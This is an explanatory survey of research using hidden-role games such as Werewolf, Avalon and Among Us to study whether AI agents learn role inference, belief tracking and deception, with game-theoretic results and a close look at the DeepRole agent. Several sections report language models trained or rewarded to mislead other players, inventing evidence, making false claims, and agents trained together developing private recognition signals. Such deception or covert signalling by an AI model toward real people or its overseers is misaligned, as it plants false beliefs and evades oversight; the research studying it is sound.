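# Hidden-role games as tests of learned belief inference and deception

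## What is a hidden-role game?

In a hidden-role game, also called a social deduction game, each player secretly belongs to a team and at least some players do not know who their teammates are. Well-known examples are Werewolf (also called Mafia), Avalon and Among Us. In all three, a small team, the informed minority, knows everyone's team and tries to hide among a larger team, the uninformed majority, most of whom know only their own role. *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the general game-theoretic form as a game in which chance splits the players into two teams, one team's gain is the other's loss, and all members of one team learn who is on which team while some members of the other do not. Majority players therefore want to share what they know only with their teammates, but they cannot tell who their teammates are.

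Since at least 2019, researchers have built computer agents to play hidden-role games, and more recently they have had language models play them. They want to know whether a machine can learn, by playing, to work out who is on which side, keep track of what other players think, and mislead them. These abilities are distinct from one another and from the ability to win.

### The three games

Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, devised Mafia in the 1980s, and Andrew Plotkin gave it the werewolf theme in 1997. The number of players and the special roles vary between versions. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public platform where language models compete, uses eight players: two Werewolves, four Villagers, a Seer and a Doctor. At night the Doctor chooses someone to protect, the Seer learns one player's role and the Werewolves choose a victim.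 By day a moderator announces any death, and the survivors debate and vote on whom to exile. The village wins by exiling both Werewolves, and the Werewolves win once they equal the others in number. Everyone sees the speeches, the votes and the role of each player who dies or is exiled, but living players' roles and the choices made at night stay secret. A player who claims to be the Seer may be the Seer or a Werewolf, and no one can immediately prove which.

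Avalon is a variant of The Resistance, a card game about spies inside a rebel group. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes a five-player game in which three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies who know each other. One Resistance member, Merlin, knows every role, and one spy is the Assassin. In each of up to five rounds, a player proposes two or three people for a mission and all five vote openly on the proposal. Once a majority approves, each person on the mission secretly plays success or fail. Resistance members must play success, and a single fail card makes the mission fail. The spies win if three missions fail or if five proposals are rejected in one round. The Resistance wins if three missions succeed, unless the Assassin then correctly identifies Merlin, in which case the spies win. The proposals, votes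 and number of fail cards are public, but the players' roles and who played which card are hidden.

Among Us is a video game released by Innersloth in 2018. Crewmates move about a spaceship doing maintenance tasks while one or more imposters among them kill crewmates out of sight. Whoever finds a body can report it, which starts a meeting where the players talk, vote, and eject the player with the most votes. Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the game in text, usually with four crewmates and one imposter on a small grid of rooms. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting the imposter, and the imposter wins by reducing the crewmates to one. Reports, chat and votes are public. Roles are hidden, players can't see what happens in rooms they aren't in, and a crewmate busy with a task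 sees nothing. Sarkar and colleagues point out that nobody can falsify a player's statements in Mafia, whereas a crewmate in Among Us may have seen the murder and so know that the imposter is lying about it.

### Why researchers use these games

Hidden-role games are practical for research because the program that runs the game deals the roles, so a researcher can compare a player's guess with the truth at any moment. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also count this as a limitation, since real social life seldom has fixed identities, discrete decisions and an agreed definition of success.

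Hidden-role games also require players to work out whom to cooperate with while they are cooperating, a problem missing from earlier landmarks of game-playing AI. Two-player poker has hidden cards but no one to cooperate with, and agents in team video games such as Dota had to coordinate but knew who was on their side. Serrino and colleagues chose Avalon because it poses this problem. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues put Werewolf alongside chess and poker for a related reason. The game adds conversation, more than two players and unequal information, and each model has to detect manipulation in some games and practise it in others, without anyone being harmed.

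Language models gave researchers another reason to study these games. The models pass many of the short-story tests that psychologists use to check whether a child understands false belief, but fail after minor changes to the story. *MINDGAMES* (2026), the report of a competition held with the NeurIPS 2025 conference, cites such failures as a reason to test models in extended play against other agents that are also reasoning about them. The organisers included a six-player Mafia game to test sustained deception. Outside games, Carminati and colleagues point to computer networks in which an attacker controls some of the machines, and to AI advisers that might try to get users to trust bad advice.

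### Inferring, tracking and changing beliefs

A role belief is a probability distribution over who holds which role, given what a player has seen. The Assassin needs little else to make the final guess at who Merlin is. A second-order belief is a player's estimate of what another player believes, for instance about the first player's role. Merlin especially needs second-order beliefs, because Merlin already knows who the spies are and must steer the team away from them without revealing that knowledge to the Assassin. Influence is the power to change what other players believe or how they vote.

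*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) gives an example of why second-order belief matters. In its game, a red player hunts a hidden general whom blue players are trying to rescue. Suppose red sees the general and can shoot while a blue player stands nearby. If blue knows that red can see the general, the shot marks the shooter as red. If not, it may pass as an ordinary move. So besides knowing where the general is, red has to estimate what blue thinks red knows. In the paper's notation, P₁,₂(A₁ is red) is player 1's estimate of the probability that player 2 gives to player 1 being red.

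In practice, a player can be good at one of the three abilities and bad at another. A Villager may identify both Werewolves but persuade no one, and a popular player may swing every vote onto the wrong person. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure "social reading" separately from "social influence". However, their reading tasks cover both inferring roles and predicting what others will do next, and a player can predict a vote from habit without estimating what the voter believes. Good play by Werewolves is also poor evidence of role inference, because a Werewolf already knows who the other Werewolf is and that everyone else is on the village side. If it is evidence of any belief-tracking, it is evidence of the second-order kind.

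### A worked inference

Suppose A is an ordinary Resistance member in five-player Avalon. Two of B, C, D and E are spies, so there are six possible pairs. With no other information, A gives each pair a probability of 1/6. B appears in three of the six, so A puts B's chance of being a spy at 1/2. B and C go on a mission, and it fails. Suppose for now that A learns only that it failed, not how many fail cards were played.

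A uses Bayes' rule, multiplying the earlier probability of each pair by the chance that this pair would have produced a failure, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The chance of a failure depends on how spies behave. The table shows the calculation for two cases, one in which a spy on a mission always sabotages it and one in which each spy sabotages half the time, independently of the other.

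| Spies | Chance of failure if spies always sabotage | A's belief afterwards | Chance of failure if each sabotages half the time | A's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 1 | 1/5 | 3/4 | 3/11 |
| B and D | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| B and E | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| C and D | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| C and E | 1 | 1/5 | 1/2 | 2/11 |
| D and E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On either assumption, the failed mission rules out D and E as the pair of spies, because two Resistance members cannot fail a mission. If spies always sabotage, the other five pairs stay equally likely, and B's chance of being a spy rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If they sabotage half the time, it rises to 7/11, or about 0.64. This chance is higher because, when spies often hold back, a mission with two spies, B and C, is more likely to fail than a mission with one. In general, if each spy sabotages with probability s, B's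 chance is (4 − s)/(6 − s), which approaches 2/3 as sabotage becomes rare.

A saw the same event in both cases and reached different numbers. Even a player who weighs the evidence carefully needs a model of how spies behave, and the spies can change their behaviour once they guess that model.

In real Avalon, A also sees the number of fail cards. Suppose there was one. If spies always sabotage, this also rules out B and C as the pair, because together they would have played two fail cards. Four possible pairs remain. B, C, D and E each have a 1/2 chance of being a spy, as they did at the start, but A now knows that one spy is B or C and the other is D or E. Separate probabilities for each player would not capture this, which is a reason to keep probabilities for whole assignments of roles. DeepRole, the Avalon agent by Serrino and colleagues, does this for all 60 assignments possible in the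 five-player game.

### Deception as a shift in belief

In ordinary usage, a deceiver intends to produce a false belief, but people disagree about whether AI systems intend anything. Researchers mostly avoid this question by defining deception by its effects. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, call a system deceptive when it systematically causes false beliefs in others to promote some outcome other than the truth, even if false belief is not its goal. A 2025 survey with the same main title also sets intentions aside and considers whether a signal leads its receiver to form false beliefs and act in ways that benefit the sender. In hidden-role games, deception in this sense is action or speech that moves another player's belief away from the truth, to the actor's advantage.

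Because the true roles are recorded, researchers can measure how far an action moves an observer's belief about the actor's role. Aitchison and colleagues divide the probability of the action under the actor's true role by its average probability over all the roles the observer still thinks possible. An observer who follows Bayes' rule multiplies their old belief in the true role by this ratio to get the new one, so a ratio below one means that the action misled the observer.

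The same calculation works for the mission. Suppose that B is a spy, C is not, and B plays success. If A thinks spies sabotage half the time, the successful mission lowers A's probability that B is a spy from 1/2 to 5/13, a ratio of about 0.77. Sabotage would have raised it to 7/11, a ratio of about 1.27. But if A thinks spies always sabotage, one success makes A wrongly certain that B is innocent and that D and E are the spies. B benefits from knowing which of these A believes, but by playing success B gives up a mission that the spies could have won.

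Defining deception this way creates two difficulties. First, we have to specify which belief we are measuring, because a lie can deceive people about one thing and not another. Sarkar and colleagues found that their trained crewmates sometimes invented evidence against the real imposter, which moved the others towards the truth about roles but away from the truth about what had happened. Second, an agent can mislead without tracking anyone's beliefs. If playing success on early missions tends to win, training may make it a habit, and the habit will fool A whether or not the agent estimates what A thinks. So a measured shift in A's belief shows that the agent influenced A, but we need separate evidence that the agent has second-order beliefs.

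### How agents learn to play

Many agents in this research use reinforcement learning. The agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and researchers don't have to collect human games. Sarkar and colleagues, for instance, train crewmates against earlier imposters and imposters against earlier crewmates. The drawback, as the worked example shows, is that an agent that has met only its own copies learns how those copies behave as spies, so its inferences may be off when a stranger sabotages more or less often.

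An outcome reward depends only on which team wins. It is simple and hard to dispute, but it arrives once per game and does not identify which remarks and votes contributed to the result. A belief reward is a training reward or loss based on how well a player predicts hidden roles or changes other players' beliefs or votes. Sarkar and colleagues use both kinds of belief reward. They penalise a crewmate for giving the true imposter a low probability, and they reward a speaker when a message raises the other crewmates' probability for the true imposter. For the imposter, they reverse the sign of the speaking reward, which rewards it for misleading the crew. Because this rewards deception directly, testing whether deception arises without such a reward requires training on outcomes alone.

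Reinforcement fine-tuning applies the same method to a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. Researchers often add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because otherwise the players may stop writing intelligible English. The original model can already accuse, bluff and make excuses to some extent, because it learned from human writing. A lie told after fine-tuning may therefore reflect an ability the model already had, so researchers have to compare the model before and after fine-tuning to attribute the lie to the game.

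### What a win can hide

Win rate alone does not reliably measure these abilities. Zhang and colleagues note that a win comes at the end of a long chain that includes other agents' mistakes and chance events. In the Among Us game, a crewmate may vote for an innocent player and still win because enough others voted for the imposter, or may vote correctly and lose.

A player's chance of winning depends partly on the role they are dealt, because the teams do not start with equal chances. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had a single language model play all eight seats of Werewolf, 500 games for each set of rules. Under the standard rules the village won 73.4 per cent of games, because the Seer could announce the role at once and the Doctor could then protect the Seer every night. After the researchers barred repeated protection, stopped the Doctor from protecting itself, and changed the rules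 on ties and speaking order, the village won 56.7 per cent. The same model played both sides, so the village's advantage did not come from having a stronger player. To rank models, the researchers used more than 31,000 games to estimate a separate contribution for each model in each role.

Opponents' mistakes can strongly affect who wins. In the Mafia games of *MINDGAMES*, a small group of entrants made an unusually large number of errors, such as invalid moves, and the organisers concluded that the rankings could reflect who survived other agents' failures as much as who played well. Even an agent that wins consistently may reason badly. In *QUACK* (2026), which covers a game where Geese are the crew and Ducks are the imposters, GPT-5.5 won 81.1 per cent of its games as a Goose, the best crew result, but 16.4 per cent of its claims about who was where were false and 12.1 per cent of its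 accusations had no support.

Many researchers therefore measure beliefs directly. For example, *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (2026) reports win rates for Werewolf, along with how often an agent's leading suspect is a werewolf and how often the agent votes in line with its own suspicion. Such figures should be compared with random guessing. In the eight-player game, a Villager who picks one of the seven other players at random on the first night will be right two times in seven, while in five-player Avalon an ordinary Resistance member who guesses at random will find a spy half the time.

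## What does optimal play require?

Random guessing gives a lower baseline for judging a player, and game theory can give an upper one by calculating how often each team would win if nobody made a mistake. Mathematicians have calculated these win rates exactly for some hidden-role games, and the strategies they found involve much less reading of other players than the games seem to require.

### Mafia without a detective

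In *Mafia*, Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) studied a basic version of the game with R players, M of them mafiosi and the rest citizens. Days and nights work as in Werewolf, but nobody has a special role and play continues until only one team survives.

The citizens' best strategy is to eliminate someone at random. To choose that person, every player announces a number, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players still alive determines who is eliminated. A single citizen who picks a number at random makes the result random, whatever the mafiosi announce, and while the citizens have a majority, their votes are enough to eliminate the chosen player. The players must announce their numbers simultaneously, because a mafioso who heard the others first could steer the sum towards a citizen.

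In this model, the citizens can't do better by debating cleverly and studying how people vote. The mafiosi know everything an ordinary citizen knows, so they can behave exactly as citizens would until they outnumber them. Under optimal play, speeches and votes therefore carry no information about roles. A citizen suspects every other survivor equally, and the victim is again random.

With this strategy, the two teams have comparable chances when M is on the order of √R. On a day with r players left, each mafioso has a 1/r chance of elimination, while the group loses two players per day and night, so the expected number of mafiosi shrinks roughly in proportion to √r. When three-quarters of the players have gone, about half the mafiosi remain. When only a handful of players are left, about M/√R of them are mafiosi. In simulations, the break-even point was close to 0.643√R, or about 64 mafiosi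 among 10,000 players. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, pointed out that the original theorem did not by itself guarantee the square-root rule, and gave bounds that support it.

In small games, the mafia's chance of winning changes less smoothly as players are added. *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives an exact formula for this chance. A lone mafioso among four players must survive one vote among four and another between two, so he wins with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Adding a fifth player raises this to 4/5 × 2/3 = 0.533, because the citizens still get only two votes and each is less likely to hit the mafioso. With nine players it is 0.406, still higher than with four. The citizens also can't enforce random voting once the teams are equal in number. *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game* (Wang, 2024) shows that werewolves in that position should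 defy the random choice whenever it falls on one of them and force a tie. In a five-player game with two werewolves that begins at night, this raises their chance of winning from 3/4 to 7/8.

### What a detective adds

A detective is Mafia's version of the Seer and checks one player each night. Braverman and colleagues proved that in a balanced game with R players, the size of the mafia is of order √R without a detective and a fixed fraction of R with a single detective. If the number of players grows a hundredfold, the mafia must grow tenfold to keep the game balanced without a detective, and a hundredfold with one. Their proof applies to mafias smaller than R/49.

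The detective helps the town most by identifying citizens. A detective who survived for R/4 rounds would identify only about half the mafiosi, and the other half could still number far more than √R, enough to win once the detective was dead. The detective does better to check players at random, send each citizen found an encrypted list of all the citizens found, and then ask the town to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The citizens on the list now know one another, as the mafiosi do. They secretly agree on a victim from outside the list and vote for that person in an anonymous ballot, while the other citizens abstain. Then all the citizens vote openly for the person chosen in the ballot. A mafioso gains nothing by posing as the detective, because the town eliminates everyone who claims to be the detective.

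This strategy depends on private messages and anonymous ballots. Wang objects that it cannot work in ordinary games, where players speak only in public and an eliminated player's role may stay secret. Braverman and colleagues also describe a version without cryptography, in which the detective waits until more than half the survivors are known citizens and then publishes the list. They could prove only that this version's chance of success is above 1/108 when the mafia is smaller than R/72. With secret messages, the citizens' chance of winning approaches certainty as the mafia's share of the players shrinks.

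### An equilibrium for hidden teams

The random vote and the secret list are techniques specific to Mafia. Carminati and colleagues wanted a definition of optimal play that would apply to any hidden-role game. They first split each player into two personalities, one that acts if the player is assigned to the majority and one that acts if the player is assigned to the minority. The other players see each action but not which personality chose it. Each personality has a fixed team, so the hidden-role game becomes an ordinary team game with twice as many players. In a second version, a single adversary controls all the minority personalities, which amounts to assuming that the minority is perfectly coordinated.

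Let x be a set of strategies for the majority personalities, y a set for the minority, and u(x, y) the majority's expected payoff. The value of the game is

max over x of min over y of u(x, y).

A hidden-role equilibrium is a choice of x that reaches this maximum or, when the players can talk, comes arbitrarily close to it. The majority picks the joint strategy that does best against a minority that knows the strategy and responds as damagingly as it can, but cannot foresee the strategy's random choices. Messages count as moves, and the majority also decides how much talking there will be.

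Game theorists more often look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. This is too weak for a team. Suppose two teammates each get 1 if both press the left button, 10 if both press the right button, and nothing if they differ. Both pressing left is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets nothing, but they would each get more if both pressed right.

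Another common approach lets teammates agree privately, before the game, on random choices they will share. Bridge partners can do this, but members of the Resistance don't yet know who their teammates are. Even a little shared randomness can reveal who is on which team, as Carminati and colleagues show with a three-player election. Two players hold majority cards and one holds a minority card. All three vote, and whoever gets a majority of the votes wins the game for their team. If the two majority cards are identical, the minority player can pretend to hold one, and the majority can do no better than elect someone at random, winning 2/3 of the time. If one majority card is marked with a dash, each majority player can truthfully announce whether their card has it. The minority player can copy only one of the two announcements, so whoever makes the other one must belong to the majority, and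 the majority wins every time. Avalon decks often have distinguishable cards for ordinary Resistance members, and players follow a strong convention of ignoring the differences.

### Why it matters who commits first

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the minimax theorem guarantees that either side can announce its strategy first without losing anything, provided it may randomise. Poker programs rely on this guarantee, but it fails in hidden-role games. Carminati and colleagues use the example of a passphrase to explain why.

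If the minority had to commit to a strategy first, the majority could then choose a long random passphrase and have all its members announce it at the same moment in the opening round. The minority's members, whose strategy was fixed before the passphrase was chosen, would almost certainly say something else, which would reveal everyone's team. If the majority commits first, the minority knows the passphrase and announces it too, so nobody learns anything. In the election with identical cards, the majority wins 2/3 of the time if it commits first and always if it commits second.

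Carminati and colleagues proved that, with private communication, making the minority commit first is equivalent to making the teams public and letting each talk in private. The order of commitment therefore matters in any game where hiding the roles makes a difference. The order generally matters in ordinary team games too, according to *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025). Letting teammates share random choices in advance makes the order irrelevant in those games, but it would reveal the teams in a hidden-role game.

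### Replacing a trusted mediator with cryptography

Players could communicate in endless ways, which makes it hard to search directly for the best joint strategy. Carminati and colleagues avoid this search by imagining a mediator who always belongs to the majority. At each step, majority players privately tell the mediator everything they have seen, the mediator recommends an action to every player, and majority players obey. Minority players may lie to the mediator, but they expose themselves if they say something that no majority player could truthfully say. Carminati and colleagues proved that the majority loses nothing by communicating this way. The problem then becomes a two-player zero-sum game between the mediator and a coordinated minority, which standard methods can solve.

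Real games have no such mediator, but the players can build a substitute with secure multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic protocols that let people compute a result from their private inputs without revealing them. The players divide the mediator's memory into coded pieces. Any group of more than half the players can reconstruct the memory, while any group of fewer than half learns nothing about it. At every turn, the players jointly compute the mediator's recommendations, and each player sees only their own. If the minority makes up less than half of the players, it can break the secrecy or corrupt the result only with a probability that the players can make tiny.

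Carminati and colleagues use a version of matching pennies as an example. Five players, one of them secretly the adversary, each pick 0 or 1 at the same time, and the majority wins only if all five bits match. With no communication, or only public communication, the majority wins 1/16 of the time, the same as if everyone flipped a coin. Private communication raises this to 1/6.

The mediator achieves this by choosing at random among the twelve strings of five bits in which at most one bit differs from the rest, and privately recommending one bit to each player. Suppose the adversary receives a 0. Six strings are equally likely:

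- In one, everyone received 0.
- In another, the other four all received 1.
- In the remaining four, exactly one of the others received 1, so the majority has already failed.

The adversary would have to play 1 to spoil the first case and 0 to spoil the second, but cannot tell the two apart. The majority therefore wins exactly one case in six. The mediator guesses who the adversary is, and because the recommendations are secret, the adversary cannot exploit the guess. Nobody deduces the adversary's identity.

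The general method computes a game's exact value in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the game's size. It requires a fixed number of players, private communication, a minority of less than half the players, and coordination within that minority. Without private communication, the problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method is known. If the minority's members act separately, it is coNP-hard, and if both conditions fail, it is harder still under standard assumptions. Werewolves and spies usually start out knowing the same things, but the coordination condition still matters because majority players can send them different private messages.

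These obstacles are typical of team games. Computing even a Nash equilibrium is believed to be intractable when both teams have at least two members, as *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) shows, although it is easy with one player on each side. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes that an exact max-min strategy may involve irrational probabilities, which a computer can only approximate. Private communication therefore makes hidden-role games unusually easy to solve.

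### Exact values for Avalon

In Avalon with up to six players, the mediator can dictate who goes on each mission, so the spies never learn different things and the coordination condition holds. Carminati and colleagues used shortcuts of this kind to shrink a game with about 10⁵⁶ distinguishable situations until they could solve it exactly. Besides Merlin, they included the spies Mordred and Morgana and the Resistance member Percival. Merlin cannot see Mordred, and Percival sees Merlin and Morgana but doesn't know which is which. All the figures in the table assume private communication and optimal play.

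| Special roles | Resistance wins, 5 players | Three missions succeed, 5 players | Spies then identify Merlin, 5 players | Resistance wins, 6 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | 0.300 | no Merlin | 0.333 |
| Merlin | 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.750 |
| Merlin, Mordred | 0.410 | 0.669 | 0.387 | 0.525 |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 0.278 | 0.500 | 0.444 | 0.291 |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 0.558 | 0.905 | 0.383 | not solved |

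With Merlin as the only special role, the Resistance always completes three missions, and the spies then identify Merlin one time in three, no better than picking one of the three Resistance members at random. The Resistance uses Merlin's knowledge without giving the spies any useful evidence of who Merlin is.

The game with two Mordreds is simple enough to follow by hand. Merlin sees no spies and so knows nothing useful. Under optimal play, the Resistance gets three attempts at a three-person mission and needs only one to succeed. Suppose only one player, A, tells the mediator that they are Merlin. The mediator sends A, B and C, then A, B and D, then A, B and E. The Resistance consists of A and two of the other four players, so the mediator tries three of the six possible teams. If the first attempt succeeds, which happens 1/6 of the time, the spies have learned nothing about Merlin and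 guess correctly with probability 1/3. If the second or third succeeds, which happens 1/3 of the time, Merlin must be A or B, and the spies guess correctly half the time. The Resistance wins with probability 1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18, or 0.278.

An ignorant Merlin still helps, because the mediator can use the Merlin card to identify one loyal player. If this Merlin were only an extra target for the spies, the figure would be 3/10 × 2/3 = 0.2.

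### What a win can show

The spies' guess in this last example is pure role inference. They know the mediator's strategy, observe which missions took place and condition on them correctly. Optimal play requires this inference, but it does not require second-order beliefs, at least from the players who carry out the strategy. The mediator's plan limits what the spies can learn about Merlin, but the algorithm that solved the game computed that plan in advance. A team of agents could follow it perfectly without ever estimating what a spy believes, and their messages would be coded fragments rather than accusations and alibis.

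So strong play does not by itself show that an agent models other minds. In Mafia without a detective, an agent that voted by adding up random numbers would play optimally without even inferring roles. The passphrase argument raises the more practical worry that agents trained together may develop a private signal. They could then beat outsiders who don't know the signal just by recognising it.

One objection is that all this holds only when the players follow a known equilibrium, and real players don't. Migdał concedes that psychology is essential to actual Mafia and that his model leaves it out. In his experience, groups of strangers usually kill someone roughly at random, while people who know each other well can pick up very faint signals. With four players and one mafioso, random voting gives the citizens a 5/8 chance of winning. If the mafioso blushes when accused, citizens who notice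 can win on the first day, but not if they keep voting at random. The objection is stronger for teammates, because a hidden-role equilibrium protects the majority against any minority strategy only if the majority's own members follow the equilibrium. Carminati and colleagues acknowledge that people cannot reasonably run the cryptographic protocols, and they leave open whether optimal play with public talk alone can be computed at all. A player among strangers at an ordinary table therefore has no equilibrium to follow and has to work out how the others are playing.

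Sometimes this does take second-order belief. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, analysed One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a variant with one night, one discussion and one vote, in which players can change roles. In their smallest case, two Werewolves face a Robber, who may swap cards with either of them and so change sides. Without discussion, the Robber swaps with one of them at random and always wins. With discussion, the outcome depends on α, the probability that the Werewolves give to the Robber not having swapped at all. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the Robber's expected payoff in the equilibria they found is

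1 + 1/(2α) − 1/(4α²).

These equilibria exist only when α is at most 1/2. The payoff is 1 when α is 1/2, but only about 0.69 when α is 0.4. The Robber therefore has to bring the Werewolves to a particular degree of doubt, whatever the Robber did, and must roughly estimate what they currently think. Jin and colleagues assume that discussion produces these beliefs and do not derive them from what the Robber says, which leaves a gap in the result. The original equilibrium also survives if everyone ignores the discussion, so the Robber must first judge whether anyone is listening.

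However, playing well against unpredictable opponents doesn't always require modeling their minds. A player can learn how often spies sabotage missions, for instance, by counting over many games. A better test of second-order belief would compare how an imposter lies to two players who have behaved alike so far but have seen different things, such as a crewmate who witnessed a murder and one who was busy with a task. An imposter that tracks beliefs should lie to them differently, while one that has learned only players' habits would have no reason to.

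## Can agents trained without language infer who is on their side?

Until about 2022, before language models became the usual players of hidden-role games, researchers mostly trained agents that had no natural language and had to judge one another by moves and votes. Some of these agents could identify the other team. But in the best-documented case, the Avalon agent DeepRole, the designers had written the reasoning about roles into the program.

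In a designed belief state like DeepRole's, programmers list the possible role assignments and write the rule for updating their probabilities. A learned belief state is whatever information about roles an agent comes to store in its memory through training. Only a learned belief state can show that agents learn to infer roles by playing, and the evidence for it from this period is limited.

### DeepRole's role belief

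DeepRole keeps a probability for every way of dealing the five-player roles. There are ten possible pairs of spies, either spy may be the Assassin, and any of the three Resistance members may be Merlin, which makes 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 assignments. Each starts at 1/60. As the game goes on, Serrino and colleagues update the probabilities with a version of Bayes' rule:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × possible(ρ, h) × π₁ × π₂ × π₃ × π₄ × π₅

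Here ρ is an assignment of roles, h is the public history of proposals, votes and mission results, and b(ρ) is the starting probability of that assignment. Each π is the probability that one player would have made the moves that ρ and h imply, given what they would know under ρ. The term possible(ρ, h) is 0 if ρ is inconsistent with h and 1 otherwise.

That term corrects an error caused by calculating each player's probability separately. Suppose B and C go on a mission and one fail card appears. If only B is a spy and spies sabotage half the time, B's card contributes a factor of 1/2 and C's a factor of 1. If both belong to the Resistance, which the fail card rules out, the program still assumes that each played success, as the rules require, and each contributes a factor of 1. The product would make this impossible assignment twice as likely as the possible one, so the term sets its likelihood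 to zero.

The π terms come from the strategy that DeepRole has calculated for each role, so the program assumes that a spy plays as DeepRole would in that role. What a failed mission implies about the players depends on how often spies sabotage, and this assumption supplies that frequency.

The 60 probabilities are based on public events, so the program can work out each player's own view by removing the role assignments that contradict that player's private knowledge. An ordinary Resistance member starts with 24 of the 60. DeepRole can use the same calculation to estimate what others make of its own moves. For example, Serrino says in MIT News' *Bot can beat humans in multiplayer hidden-role games* that if the bot has been on a two-player mission that failed, it probably won't propose that pair again, since the others know that one of the two is a spy. This second-order belief is designed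 rather than learned, and it is accurate only if the others reason roughly as DeepRole does.

### What DeepRole learns

DeepRole chooses its moves using counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program improves a strategy by repeatedly playing against itself. At each decision, the program calculates how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. It adds these differences, called regrets, to running totals, resets negative totals to zero, and then chooses actions in proportion to the totals. If approving a team has a total of 3 and rejecting it has a total of 1, the next strategy approves the team three times in four. The method is called "counterfactual" because it weights each result by how likely the other players' moves were to lead to that decision, as if the player making it had been trying to get there.

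CFR converges to a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but it has no such guarantee with five players. It also may not find the hidden-role equilibria that Carminati and colleagues later calculated for Avalon. Serrino and colleagues therefore had to test experimentally whether it produced strong play.

Avalon is too large to search to the end, so DeepRole looks ahead to the next proposal and uses a neural network to estimate how each player will fare from there. This approach comes from DeepStack, a poker program. DeepRole has 45 of these networks, one for each combination of score and proposal number. While the game is undecided, each side can have won zero, one or two missions, which gives nine possible scores, and each round allows up to five proposals. Each network takes as input the proposer's identity and the 60 probabilities. It returns a value for each piece of private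 knowledge a player might have, such as being Merlin and seeing that players 2 and 3 are spies.

Inside each network, a win-probability layer estimates the Resistance's chance of winning under each of the 60 assignments, and fixed arithmetic turns these estimates into values for the players. In one illustration, an assignment has a probability of 0.15, and the Resistance would win 96 per cent of the time under it. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, this assignment contributes 0.15 × (0.96 − 0.04) = 0.138 to the value of each Resistance role in it, and −0.138 to each spy role. A network without the layer must estimate 300 values, one per player per assignment, and learns only imperfectly that teammates win and lose together. Networks with the layer made smaller errors and needed less training data.

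Serrino and colleagues trained the networks from the end of the game backwards, so that each network could use the ones already trained for later stages. For each network they drew 120,000 situations with randomly generated beliefs, ran CFR on each for 1,500 iterations, and trained the network on the resulting values. The process took about two days on 480 processor cores and used no human games. The networks only have to learn what a given belief is worth to each player, not how to form one.

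### Tests against programs and people

The researchers first compared DeepRole with five other programs, including a random player, a hand-written player that used logical elimination, and two that searched by random simulation. For each group of four players, they used more than 20,000 games to compare how often a fifth player won as DeepRole and as one of the alternatives. When the group included at least two DeepRoles, the fifth player always won more often as DeepRole.

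They also removed parts of the program. The agent was weaker without the win-probability layer, and weaker still when the deduction term was removed too. Without deduction, the agent still had a belief about roles, but that belief could give weight to impossible assignments. The test therefore shows that errors in this belief made the agent lose more games.

DeepRole then played people on ProAvalon, a website for playing Avalon. The humans knew which players were bots and could chat freely, while DeepRole neither read nor wrote chat. The table gives the fifth player's win rate in percent, with standard errors in brackets.

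| Fifth player's team | DeepRole with four humans | Human with four humans | DeepRole with four DeepRoles | Human with four DeepRoles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 60.0 (5.5) | 48.1 (1.2) | 46.9 (0.6) | 38.8 (1.3) |
| Resistance | 51.4 (8.2) | 40.3 (1.5) | 34.4 (0.7) | 25.6 (1.5) |
| Spies | 67.4 (7.1) | 59.7 (1.9) | 65.6 (0.9) | 57.8 (2.0) |

DeepRole's lead over human players, with a win rate of 60.0 per cent to their 48.1, is less secure than it looks. It played only 80 games with four humans. It was a spy in 43 of them, although only two of the five players in each game are spies, and spies win more often. With the usual mix of roles, its win rate would be about 57.8 per cent, a lead of roughly 10 points with a standard error of nearly 6. The human figure is based on 1,675 results, with exactly three Resistance results for every two spy results, so it appears to count all five players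 in each of 335 games.

The games in which DeepRole played for the Resistance matter most for role inference, because spies know the teams from the start. DeepRole played 37 of these games with four humans and won 51.4 per cent, compared with 40.3 per cent for humans. That difference is not much larger than its standard error, and in about a third of such games DeepRole would normally be Merlin, who also knows who the spies are.

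The results with four DeepRoles come from many more games, and a fifth DeepRole clearly did better than a human fifth player. Some of that advantage may arise because a fifth DeepRole, unlike a human, plays exactly as the other four assume it will. When all five players were DeepRoles, the Resistance won 34.4 per cent of the time, about half of the 66.7 per cent possible with private communication and optimal play. Much of that shortfall may be because DeepRole doesn't talk to the other players.

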